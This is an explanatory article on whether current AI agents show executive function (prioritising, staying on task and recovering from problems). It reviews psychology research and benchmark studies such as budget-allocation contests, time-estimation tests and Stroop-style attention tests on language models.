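# Can current AI systems prioritise, stay focused and recover from unexpected problems?

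## The claim, and what its terms mean

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. Since 2023 developers have also run these models as agents. Software gives the model tools and lets it act, see the result and act again, for minutes or for days, on jobs such as fixing a program or setting up an online shop. Besides knowledge, such jobs require the ability to decide what matters most, keep at it, and cope when something breaks. Psychologists call these abilities executive function, and some critics hold that today's AI systems lack them.

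In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Steve Newman reviewed it as an agent in *GPT-5*, published in the AI newsletter Second Thoughts. He thought it was quite a good model but a hopeless agent. Given a week to play computer games, GPT-5 had spent five hours on sharing a spreadsheet. Newman thought this suggested "a lack of training on the importance of setting priorities", but he offered that as a guess and admitted it was hard to say exactly why such capable models did so badly at open-ended work. He also noted that the complaint was new. When he speculated about GPT-5 in April 2024, he had not thought to ask whether it could set priorities, because the models of the time failed long before priorities could matter.

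Rob Dearborn made the claim in more general terms on 1 December 2025, when he argued that models lack executive function. On 15 December he wrote that he had underrated Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from Anthropic. Because assessments can change this quickly, it is worth asking which model any claim about the limits of AI systems concerns, and when it was made.

### How a model becomes an agent

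A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. The original GPT-4 had a window of at most 32,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, and GPT-5 had one of 400,000 tokens. The model cannot use text outside the window unless it is put back in.

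Inside the window, the model relates tokens to one another by an operation called self-attention. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The name can mislead, because psychologists use "attention" to mean the ability to stay with what matters to a goal and ignore the rest. A model can compute self-attention correctly at every token and still drift from its task.

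The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model a goal, some instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a file editor. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model says the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or money. During the run, the only record of what has happened is the context, plus any files or notes the harness keeps. When the context outgrows the model's window, the harness has to cut or summarise it.

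Toran Bruce Richards built an early agent of this kind, AutoGPT, shortly after GPT-4 came out. A user typed in a goal, anything from writing an email to building a business, and AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for a first step, then repeatedly for the next one. According to Second Thoughts, the results were poor. AutoGPT drew up overcomplicated plans, repeatedly tried the same failed action, and lost track of what it was doing. The complaints about priorities, focus and recovery all applied to agents from the start. Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times since then, and the open question is how many of its failures remain.

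People in the field use the word "agent" loosely, which can shift blame for a failure from one part of a system to another. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses it for the harness alone, meaning a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex that connects a model to a codebase. He complains that the models keep getting better while these programs stay bad. One of them, OpenCode, split a simple feature for his file-sharing app into ten subtasks and did them one by one, though he saw no reason not to run them in parallel. This is a single developer's experience, and the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the harness or the model was at fault. OpenCode may have had no means of running subtasks in parallel, or it may have had one that the model never used. Finding out would require changing the model while keeping the harness, or the other way round.

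### Executive function in psychology

Friedman and Miyake (2016), in *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, define executive functions as high-level processes that control lower-level ones in the service of goal-directed behaviour. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, write that this control lets people break out of habits, evaluate risks, plan, prioritise and sequence their actions, and cope with novel situations. Critics say AI agents lack much the same abilities, so it is reasonable to borrow the term.

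Most research works with something narrower. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested 137 college students to see whether three functions that psychologists often postulated were really separate:

- Shifting is switching between tasks or rules, as when a reader leaves an article to answer an urgent email and then comes back. In a typical test, a cue before each trial tells people whether to classify a number-letter pair by the number or by the letter, and the experimenter measures how much a switch slows them down.
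- Inhibition is holding back an automatic response in favour of the one the task requires. The Stroop test presents the word "red" in blue ink and asks for the colour of the ink.
- Updating is checking new information for relevance and letting it replace what has gone stale. People may have to repeat the last three letters of a running string, for instance, dropping the oldest letter each time a new one arrives.

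No single test isolates any of these functions. The Stroop test also measures reading and colour vision, so somebody can do badly on it for reasons unrelated to inhibition. The researchers therefore gave three tests for each function and used factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what several measures have in common. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* reports that the tests had loadings of between 0.40 and 0.71 on their factors. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test that its factor explains, which was about half for the best test and a sixth for the worst. The three factors also correlated with one another. When the researchers added a common factor to the analysis, shifting and updating still explained some additional variation, but inhibition did not.

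Psychologists have not settled what this common factor is. Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) argue in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* that it is only the speed at which people take in information. *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* sets out a long-running dispute over whether executive functions are general mechanisms or work differently from one task to the next. If speed explains why people's scores on different tests correlate, there is no particular reason to expect a language model's scores on the same tests to correlate. And if the functions depend on the task, a model could pass every laboratory test of shifting and still fail when a website changes its layout.

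### Where prioritising, focus and recovery fit

Google DeepMind has made the most systematic attempt to apply these terms to machines. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including executive functions. Their appendix lists six executive functions: setting and maintaining goals, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, resolving conflicts between goals or pieces of information, and working memory. Inhibition corresponds to inhibitory control, shifting to cognitive flexibility, and updating mostly to working memory. They propose to measure each faculty by giving the same private tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical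 systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition to build the missing tests. They named five abilities where the gap in evaluation was largest, including executive functions, attention and metacognition, which is a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking.

The taxonomy covers what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. This partly answers an objection from zxsimon in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. zxsimon's team won the competition's prize for executive functions, but zxsimon still finds it weird to credit language models with cognitive abilities, and argues that models behave like people but work differently inside. That may well be right, but we can still ask whether an agent kept to its goal.

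Of the three abilities in dispute, prioritising fits accounts of executive function least well. It means giving limited time or effort to what matters most and leaving the rest. Snyder and colleagues mention it by name, but it is not among Miyake's three functions. The psychologist Adele Diamond treats inhibition, working memory and flexibility as a core on which people build planning and problem solving, and *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children* places prioritising among the abilities built on that core. DeepMind's list has no entry for it, though goal setting, planning and conflict resolution each cover part of it. An agent could be good at all three and still spend its time on the wrong task because it misjudged what the work was worth to the person who asked for it. No standard test of executive function measures that kind of judgement.

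Focus fits better, though it covers two abilities: inhibition, which means following an instruction against habit, and keeping a goal in force over time. DeepMind's taxonomy splits the second between goal maintenance and sustained attention, which it places under the separate faculty of attention. The difficulty is scale, because a Stroop trial is over in moments, whereas an agent may have to hold on to an instruction for days, across a text that no longer fits its context window. Focus then becomes largely a question of memory. More focus is not always better, since an agent that concentrated perfectly might not notice that its task had become pointless. Burnell and colleagues point to a balance between shutting out distraction and staying alert to unexpected changes.

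Recovering from a problem involves noticing it, finding the cause, fixing it and resuming the task. DeepMind's taxonomy separates these steps. It places error monitoring and error correction under metacognition, changing approach under cognitive flexibility, and diagnosis under reasoning. Monitoring and correction concern a system's own errors, but many of the problems that stop an agent come from outside, such as a tool that crashes or a page that fails to load.

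Distinguishing the steps is still useful because an agent can manage one and fail the next. In one of zxsimon's games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes midway. One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. The model detected its error without correcting it, so it would have passed a test that only asked whether it had gone wrong.

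### What "lack" can mean

The claim that AI systems lack executive function has at least three readings, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strongest reading of the claim is that current AI systems lack the ability. To support this, a tester would have to show that they fail even on easy cases, under many different prompts and in more than one harness. zxsimon points out that any score depends on both what a model can do and how well the test brings it out, and a change of wording may measurably raise or lower a model's performance. Even repeated failure would not quite prove that the ability is absent, because a better prompt might still reveal it. Success is stronger evidence, since a model that reliably sets sensible priorities on tasks that cannot have been in its training data has the ability. Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private for this reason.

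A weaker reading is that the ability is present but unreliable. Evidence for this would be a success rate that varies between attempts or falls as the task grows. SciTechDaily's *Even GPT-5 Failed This Human Attention Test* reports that Suketu Patel's team found such a fall when they gave models up to GPT-5 a version of the Stroop test with longer and longer lists. In long jobs, unreliability is easy to mistake for a missing ability. If an agent takes the right step 99 times in 100, and its slips are independent of one another, it will get through a hundred steps without a slip only about 37% of the time. Someone who sees only the end result would think the agent cannot stay on task, even though checking individual steps would show that it nearly always does.

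The ability may also depend on help from the harness. This idea goes back to the days of AutoGPT, when *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed such software as a way to give a model executive function and a memory for events. The test is to run one model on the same tasks with and without the help, which might be a task list, a store of notes or a second model that checks the work. If performance collapses without it, the ability belongs to the model and harness together. A plan still counts as the model's work if the harness only stores it, but not if the harness supplies it.

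The difference between ability and tendency applies to all of these terms. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will tend to do, and leave tendencies largely outside their framework. Newman's remark about GPT-5 is more naturally a claim about tendency, since a model never trained to act on priorities might still rank its tasks sensibly when asked. Asking for a ranking therefore helps tell the two apart. If an agent ranks sharing the spreadsheet last and then goes back to sharing it, it lacks the tendency to act on what it can work out. This test works only if the prompt doesn't already set the priorities. An agent that moves on after being told to "spend no more than ten minutes on the spreadsheet" has only followed an instruction, because the person who wrote it did the prioritising.

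### Testing the model or the whole system

If the harness can supply part of the ability, a tester has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and instructions. They argue that developers often do not disclose how their products work internally, and that it may not be possible to separate the parts cleanly. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. They add that the human brain is modular too, with interconnected systems that have different functions.

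They concede that on this approach, the intelligence testers credit to a model depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet when asked about historical events, the test measures its searching rather than its memory.

Testing the whole system makes sense for somebody deciding whether to give an agent a week's work. But critics are usually making a claim about models, and results for whole systems are evidence about that claim only when the comparison uses the same harness throughout. Similarly, if a new model in a new harness finishes more tasks than last year's pair, the gain may come from either. For comparisons with people, Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants get the same tools as the system. By that standard, a person compared with an agent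 that keeps its plan in a file should have a notebook.

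## Setting priorities when time and effort are limited

An agent has to prioritise only when it can't do everything worth doing. Planning, by contrast, means working out the steps of a job and their order. Someone cooking dinner for friends has to plan, but has to prioritise only if there isn't time to make every dish. Similarly, an agent that starts with the tasks marked "urgent" has to prioritise only if it can't finish them all.

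Suppose an office assistant has 12 hours and four jobs, listed here in the order they arrived. An unfinished job is worth nothing.

| Job | Hours needed | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the archive | 10 | 5 |
| Correct the invoice template | 3 | 4 |
| Reply to a supplier | 2 | 3 |
| Repair the payment page | 7 | 8 |

An assistant who does the jobs in the order they come spends ten hours on the archive, then two on the invoice template without finishing it, and earns 5 points. One who gives each job three hours finishes the template and the reply, and earns 7 points. The best choice is to skip the archive and do the other three jobs, which take exactly 12 hours and earn 15 points.

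Doing the most valuable jobs first doesn't work either. The assistant repairs the payment page, moves on to the archive because it is worth the next most, and runs out of time with 8 points. An hour on the archive earns only half a point, while an hour on any other job earns more than a point. Choosing well therefore requires knowing what each job is worth and how long it will take, and then acting on that knowledge. Splitting time equally requires no such knowledge, so it is a useful baseline for judging whether an assistant's choices helped or hurt its score.

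### Six problems on one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to language models. It gave each model six problems at a time and a single budget to share among them. There were 50 sets each for olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning puzzles. Each set contained three problems that models tend to solve briefly, two that take longer and one that takes longest, in random order and without labels. Every correct answer earned one point, so the value of each problem was known and a model only had to judge how much of the budget it would take.

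Some models write much more than others, so the researchers first measured how much each one used on the sets with no limit. They then gave it a budget of either 20% of that amount ("strong pressure") or 80% ("moderate pressure"). The budget was a number of tokens in the tool-free setting and a number of commands and programs the model could run in the agentic setting. Reading files and writing down answers did not count towards the budget.

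The researchers also gave each model every problem on its own, with five runs at each of five budget sizes. They used these 25 runs per problem to calculate which split of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. They call the result the oracle because it relies on knowledge the model didn't have when it started. The main results cover six models from 2026. The table shows correct answers out of six, averaged over the three subjects, with the oracle's score in brackets.

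| Model | No tools, strong pressure | No tools, moderate pressure | Tools, strong pressure | Tools, moderate pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.0 (3.7) | 3.3 (4.8) | 3.8 (5.1) | 4.2 (5.4) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.6 (3.6) | 3.9 (5.0) | 4.0 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.3) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 (2.8) | 2.0 (3.3) | 3.4 (4.3) | 4.1 (5.1) |
| Hy-3 | 1.7 (2.9) | 3.3 (4.2) | 1.3 (3.2) | 1.2 (4.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 (1.5) | 2.2 (2.9) | 2.5 (4.0) | 4.6 (5.4) |
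| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 (3.1) | 3.1 (4.2) | 3.5 (4.0) | 4.8 (5.1) |

The oracle was ahead in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, pressure and subject. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 problems out of six. As a share of the oracle's score, the gap was smaller with tools in 27 of 36 comparisons, and smaller under moderate pressure in 23 of 36. Prompt length explains little of the gap. When the researchers showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, the models' success rate fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

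Some of the scores are less informative than they seem. The one tie came from Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools under strong pressure, where its budget was a single action, which left little to allocate. Many of the other agentic budgets under strong pressure were only two actions. The researchers also switched off extended thinking in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because their developers don't reveal that text. As a result, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens to solve six abstract reasoning problems under strong pressure without tools, which is a way hardly anyone would use the model.

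### Why equal shares could win

Under moderate pressure and without tools, several models would apparently have done better by dividing their effort equally than they did by choosing how to divide it. Wang and colleagues count three of the six models in their abstract but name four in the body of the paper: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

One possible reason is that the models tended to work through the problems in the order given. Although that order was random, every model got the sixth problem right less often than the first, at both levels of pressure. Under strong pressure, the first problem took up 21% to 53% of a model's output, when an equal share would be 17%. But under moderate pressure it took up only 17% to 24%, so the order can't be the main reason equal shares did better there.

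The size of the share probably matters more. An equal share of a moderate budget is about 13% of what the model would use on the whole set without a budget. That is enough for many of the easier problems, which made up half of each set, and it guarantees every problem a serious attempt. When the budget is very tight, the shares can become too small to be useful. An equal share of GPT-5.5's abstract reasoning budget would have been six tokens per problem, and its score with equal shares was close to zero.

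The method of comparison also favours equal shares. The researchers calculated the equal-shares score from 25 solo runs of each problem, without running the models with six separate budgets. They counted a problem as solved if any of those runs reached the right answer within a sixth of the shared budget, whereas a model's own score is an average over five attempts at the whole set. If a model solves a problem within a sixth of the budget one time in five, that problem would almost certainly earn a full point under equal shares, but only a fifth of a point on average in the model's own attempts.

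The oracle benefits from luck in a similar way. For each problem, it can pick the budget size with the highest success rate, based on only five runs at each size. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time whatever its budget. The chance that at least one of the five budget sizes will show four or more successes is about two in three. If the overall limit allows that size, the oracle can then assume that the model solves the problem at least 80% of the time.

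Models sometimes lose points for reasons unrelated to how they allocate their token budget. DeepSeek-Chat, a seventh model in the study, solved one programming problem with 173 tokens when given it alone. In a contest, it spent about 322 tokens on the same problem but misread the rule it was supposed to check and got the answer wrong, with about two thirds of its budget unspent. It is not clear that allocating more tokens to the problem would have helped.

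So the gap to the oracle exaggerates how badly these models set priorities. But the weakness is probably real, because many of the transcripts show models spending budget on the wrong problems. Ten annotators read 18,000 transcripts and assigned a cause to each problem that the oracle would have spent budget on and the model missed. Under strong pressure, the most common cause for four models was that they had spent the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42% of the misses for GLM-5.2, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3.

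Under moderate pressure, the most common fault was instead stopping after partial progress, at 38% for both GLM-5.2 and Hy-3, 55% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This makes sense because a model with a very small budget mostly has to choose which problems to attempt, while a model with a larger budget mostly has to judge how long to stay with each one. Qwen3.7-Max fits neither pattern, since its most common fault at both levels was starting on a problem too late. Only one annotator read each transcript, so it is unknown how often two would have agreed.

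The clearest failure in the paper again involves DeepSeek-Chat, which had ten actions for six programming problems. It wrote, "I have 10 counted steps. Let me start with Problem C," and then used all ten on that problem. It wrote a program, rewrote it, repaired it until it compiled and tested it once. The program was wrong, and the contest score was zero. In solo runs, the model had solved four of the other five problems with two actions each. Starting with Problem C was reasonable because it was in the easy group, but the model's mistake was to keep going after several failed repairs without considering whether another problem had become a better use of its remaining actions.

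Models varied widely in how often they reconsidered their strategy. In the agentic setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed strategy in response to something new in 39% to 63% of runs. Hy-3 and GPT-5.5 never did, by the annotators' fairly strict standard.

The researchers also required three models under strong pressure to try every problem once before using a second action on any of them. In programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. In the other two subjects, some scores rose and others fell, with Hy-3's score for abstract reasoning dropping from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that a compiler or a test quickly shows whether a program is worth more effort, while a brief attempt at a mathematics problem reveals little. The size of the budgets may matter just as much.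 These models had seven or eight actions in programming, enough to try all six problems once, but only two or three in the other subjects.

Wang and colleagues argue that general ability doesn't predict how well a model divides a budget. They compared the gaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score, and found no significant correlation in any subject or setting. But they had index scores for only five models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and in programming with tools the more capable models did tend to have smaller gaps.

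### Urgent cases in a simulated rescue

*Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (Silva and Macharet, 2025) describes a simulation in which some tasks mattered more than others, whereas every problem in R³-Bench was worth the same. Teams of agents moved through connected rooms with limited supplies of water, food and medicine. Each victim needed particular supplies, and the prompt labelled each victim as urgent or not urgent. The agents knew the whole map and announced their moves to one another. The study tested eight open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which was small even in 2025.

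For comparison, other agents followed a fixed rule. Each went to the victim whose needs it could best meet, preferred the nearest, and skipped anyone a closer agent could fully help. They used urgency only to break ties. These agents rescued 34 victims. The best model, Cogito 32B, rescued 28.5 on average, and the worst, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, rescued 20. But all eight models took fewer steps to help the urgent victims than the fixed-rule agents did.

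The two results are compatible. A rule that mostly ignores urgency is easy to beat at reaching urgent victims, and the models lost many of their victims for other reasons. Some agents got lost, some ended the mission while they could still help, and one wrongly treated a victim as already helped. Others did allocate badly, going to victims whose needs didn't match the supplies they carried.

The models' success with urgent cases is only modest evidence that they can prioritise, because they were told which victims were urgent. A harder test would describe one victim as bleeding heavily and another as thirsty, and leave the models to work out whom to help first.

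### Judging how long work takes

The assistant with four jobs knew how long each would take, but a language model has to estimate this. It has no internal clock, so it can infer that time has passed only from what appears in its context, such as a timestamp in a log.

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds each of 68 short tasks would take them, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long, and the older GPT-4o's were typically 3.6 times too long. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their guesses did not correlate significantly with the real times. In a further test with six longer agent tasks, the estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

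Setting priorities often depends on judging which of two jobs will take longer. The models were almost always right on random pairs of tasks, but Garikaparthi considered these pairs too easy, since one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 harder pairs that Garikaparthi put together, the models scored between 46% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 got only two right out of 11 pairs in which the task labelled as harder was actually quicker.

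An agent could still plan its day adequately despite this failure, which the paper treats as serious. In one of the 11 pairs, the tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, so confusing them would make little difference. A score of two or fewer out of 11 would also occur by chance about once in 30 attempts, and testing four models made at least one such score more likely. The near-perfect scores on ordinary pairs are more relevant to setting priorities, because a mistake about which job is longer does the most harm when the difference is large.

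Newer models can also tell long tasks from short ones. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects lasting many hours. Forecasts of how long the tasks would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too long. But the forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol erred mainly by consistently overestimating, by a factor of about three.

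A consistent overestimate does less harm than a random one. If the office assistant thought every job would take three times as long as it does, it would still rank the jobs correctly by value per hour. But it would believe that 12 hours was enough for the invoice template or the reply but not both, and it would turn down the payment page. Anyone able to track the time would notice the mistake after finishing the first job in a third of the expected time, and could then choose again.

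Agents can do this too, provided they can see the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. When Sol could see timestamps and other clues, its answers were typically within about 7% of the real time. Without them, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. A harness that hides the time therefore makes it much harder for a model to manage its time.

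An agent that divides a day among several jobs must also keep to the time allotted to each. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by asking the agents to work on each task for a set period, using three different periods per task in separate runs. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as it estimated the task needed. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times.

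Fable ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models ran in Codex, so the harness might have caused the difference between them. To check, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks. The difference between the two models hardly changed, so most of it comes from the models.

An agent can finish on time without using its time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 agentic runs that Astra had finished on time. Near the end of 11 runs, it was still improving its result or running something it needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was waiting for the time to run out. Extra time usually didn't help either. For all three agents, nearly two thirds of tasks earned the same score in the longest run as in the shortest.

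Fable's habit of stopping when it thinks it has finished may therefore be better for an agent with other work waiting, even though it follows the instruction poorly. The habit does sometimes lower its score. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each run had only one task, so the experiment tests whether an agent can keep to an allotted time, but not how it would decide how much time to give each task.

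Even an agent that knows how much time it has may use it badly. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks from research on language models, which could take from two to 36 hours. In one case, an agent with about 21 hours left had started a training run that needed about ten. It decided that progress was too slow and its time too limited, so it killed the run and looked for a simpler approach that might train faster, and this made the result worse. Wu and colleagues call this impatience. Abandoning a slow job can be sensible if a quicker one looks promising, but this agent could have let the run finish and still had about 11 hours for the simpler approach.

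This is one illustrative case, and the paper doesn't name the model. The agents in the study used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, all from 2025. In the logs, some models were better at waiting than others. Once training began, GPT-5 tended to fall into a rapid loop of actions that ended its run early, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 reliably paused until there was something to do.

### When the agent has to find out what matters

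In most of these tests, the researchers had already done part of the prioritising. Wang and colleagues told the models that each problem was worth one point and how much budget remained, and Silva and Macharet told them who was urgent. At work, people seldom attach values to tasks, so an agent has to infer the values from what its employer says and does, or ask. It may not have a list of tasks to choose from either, because much of the job is noticing what needs doing.

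A good score on a test that states the value of each task is therefore weak evidence that an agent would set sensible priorities in an office. A bad score is somewhat stronger evidence that it wouldn't, since an agent that chooses badly when it knows the value of every task is unlikely to choose better when it has to guess. But an agent with a bad score might still do better in an office, where differences in value are often enormous and limits are rarely as tight as 36 tokens. It takes less judgement to see that a broken payment page matters more than an untidy archive than to tell which of six unfamiliar mathematics problems needs the least work.

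The games week mentioned earlier is closer to real work. It took place in AI Village, a project in which several models run more or less continuously and pursue a common goal. The models were told to complete as many games as possible in a week of five three-hour days. According to Second Thoughts, GPT-5 spent a day and a half, or 30% of its time, writing a scoresheet of which agent was winning and trying to share it with the others. The scoresheet had sensible headings but little useful data. GPT-5 spent the rest of the week on Minesweeper and never came close to winning a game.

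GPT-5 struggled with the dialog box for sharing a document, so a job that takes a person a minute or two took hours. Work on a scoresheet doesn't complete any games, but starting to share a spreadsheet is reasonable if the job looks likely to take two minutes. GPT-5's mistake was carrying on once the job turned out to take far longer, much as DeepSeek-Chat did with Problem C. Being better at clicking the right button would have hidden this failure to set priorities without fixing it. The episode is also a single run of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

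The scoresheet may have been useful. The instruction didn't ask for one, but a contest with several players needs some way of keeping score, and the people running the project might have wanted one. If they did, a few minutes' work on it would have been worthwhile. GPT-5 could have found out by asking, since the agents in AI Village can talk to one another and to a human audience.

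## Holding to an instruction against distraction

An agent that has chosen the right job can still do it wrong by drifting from its instructions. Suppose a company asks a translator to put a manual into French but leave the product names in English. Translators habitually translate everything, so leaving a product name alone takes inhibition. Following the rule to the last page takes goal maintenance. A translator who leaves the names in English on page one but translates them on page ten has shown inhibition but has not maintained the goal.

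A list of Stroop items can test both abilities quickly. For example, the words GREEN, BLUE, RED might be printed in red, green and blue ink, in that order. Someone naming the inks should answer "red, green, blue", but someone who slips into reading will answer "green, blue, red". People slip because they have practised reading words far more than naming colours. The same is true of language models, which developers train mostly on text. Psychologists also use matching lists, with RED in red ink and so on, where reading and naming give the same answer. If people do well on those and badly on mismatched lists, the conflict between word and ink is probably the cause.

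### Longer and longer lists

*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) first reported the failure on longer Stroop lists mentioned earlier, and PNAS Nexus published the full study in June 2026. Most of its results concern GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024. According to *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers showed each model an image of between one and 40 words and asked it either to read the words or to name their colours. Each list contained colour words in matching colours, colour words in mismatched colours, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, or strings of the letter X.

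Both models read the words almost perfectly and named colours well when the words matched them. When the words didn't match, accuracy fell steeply as the lists got longer, but press accounts differ on how far. The journal's release, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, reports 15% accuracy for GPT-4o on 40 words, and TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives the same figure. Dolan's article gives 1%.

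The 15% figure is for lists in which every word was mismatched, and the 1% most likely refers to the mismatched words in mixed lists. For those words, the release puts accuracy near zero and heise's *Stroop effect* reports 0% at 40 words. The table labels the figures on that assumption and has a dash where the press accounts give no number.

| Model | Words scored | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
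|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All-mismatched lists | 91% | 57% | 22% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All-mismatched lists | – | – | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Mismatched words in mixed lists (probably) | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mismatched words in mixed lists (probably) | – | – | – | 10% |

People stay at about 95% even in sessions of up to an hour, according to TechRadar.

In the all-mismatched lists, GPT-4o got between four and six colours right, however long the list was. That would happen if it followed the instruction for about five words and then slipped into reading, which would be a failure of goal maintenance more than of inhibition. But the averages don't show where in the list the errors fell, and Claude's results don't fit the pattern. Claude got about 15 colours right in lists of 20 but only about ten in lists of 40, so on average it did worse on the first 20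 words of the longer lists than on the 20-word lists.

A model can recognise the Stroop test and still make mistakes on it. In January 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, without any instructions. It identified the test and gave a colour for each word, but got three of the ten wrong. This was one conversation, so it only illustrates the problem.

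In September 2025, the researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a smaller sample. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements. The press has not published reliable figures for the individual models. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that all three fell to near 0% on mismatched words in mixed lists, but the journal's release gives that figure for the main experiments and says only that the newer models had similar results. The study therefore supports a claim about models up to autumn 2025. The researchers blame the design of the transformer, which would extend the claim to later models, but test scores alone cannot show that the design is the cause.

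### Could the models have misread the images?

A model might name the wrong colours because it can't see them properly, not because it fails to keep to the instruction. The strings of X help to check this. Each had as many letters as a colour word, so the images were about as crowded and the lists just as long. Patel told Dolan that accuracy on these strings was nearly perfect. The models could therefore make out small coloured letters, tell the colours apart and keep their place in the list.

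Random guessing doesn't explain the results either, because guessing among six colours would be right about one time in six. Reading every word aloud would give a score of zero on the mismatched ones, so scores of 0% or 1% in mixed lists suggest that the models were reading the words.

But the strings of X can't rule out a subtler fault in how the model encodes the image. Part of the network has to convert the image into numbers before the model can name anything in it. For the word RED in blue ink, those numbers might record the word clearly and the ink only faintly, leaving the model short of information about the colour before it applied the instruction. A string of X wouldn't reveal this fault because it contains no word to interfere with how the ink is recorded.

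The office words are a better check, because they are real words but don't name a rival colour. TechRadar quotes the study as finding lower accuracy on mismatched lists than on neutral ones, which suggests that the conflict between word and colour itself lowers accuracy. However, heise reports that the models were completely correct only on the strings of X, so ordinary words may also reduce it. Accuracy dipped even on matching lists at 40 words. Reading those words instead of identifying their colours would still have given the right answers, so at least a little of the decline has some other cause.

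### Conflict without images

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of vision in *CogBattery* by turning the Stroop test into text. The prompt gave the model a word and a written label for its colour, and the model had to answer with the label and ignore the word. They tested 54 models that anyone can download, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, and compared the results with published data from 521 people who had taken the ordinary version.

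People answered 97.6% of matching trials correctly and 92.5% of mismatched ones, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of mismatched trials, compared with 4.2% for people. So a conflict between word and colour disrupts many models even when the prompt states the colour.

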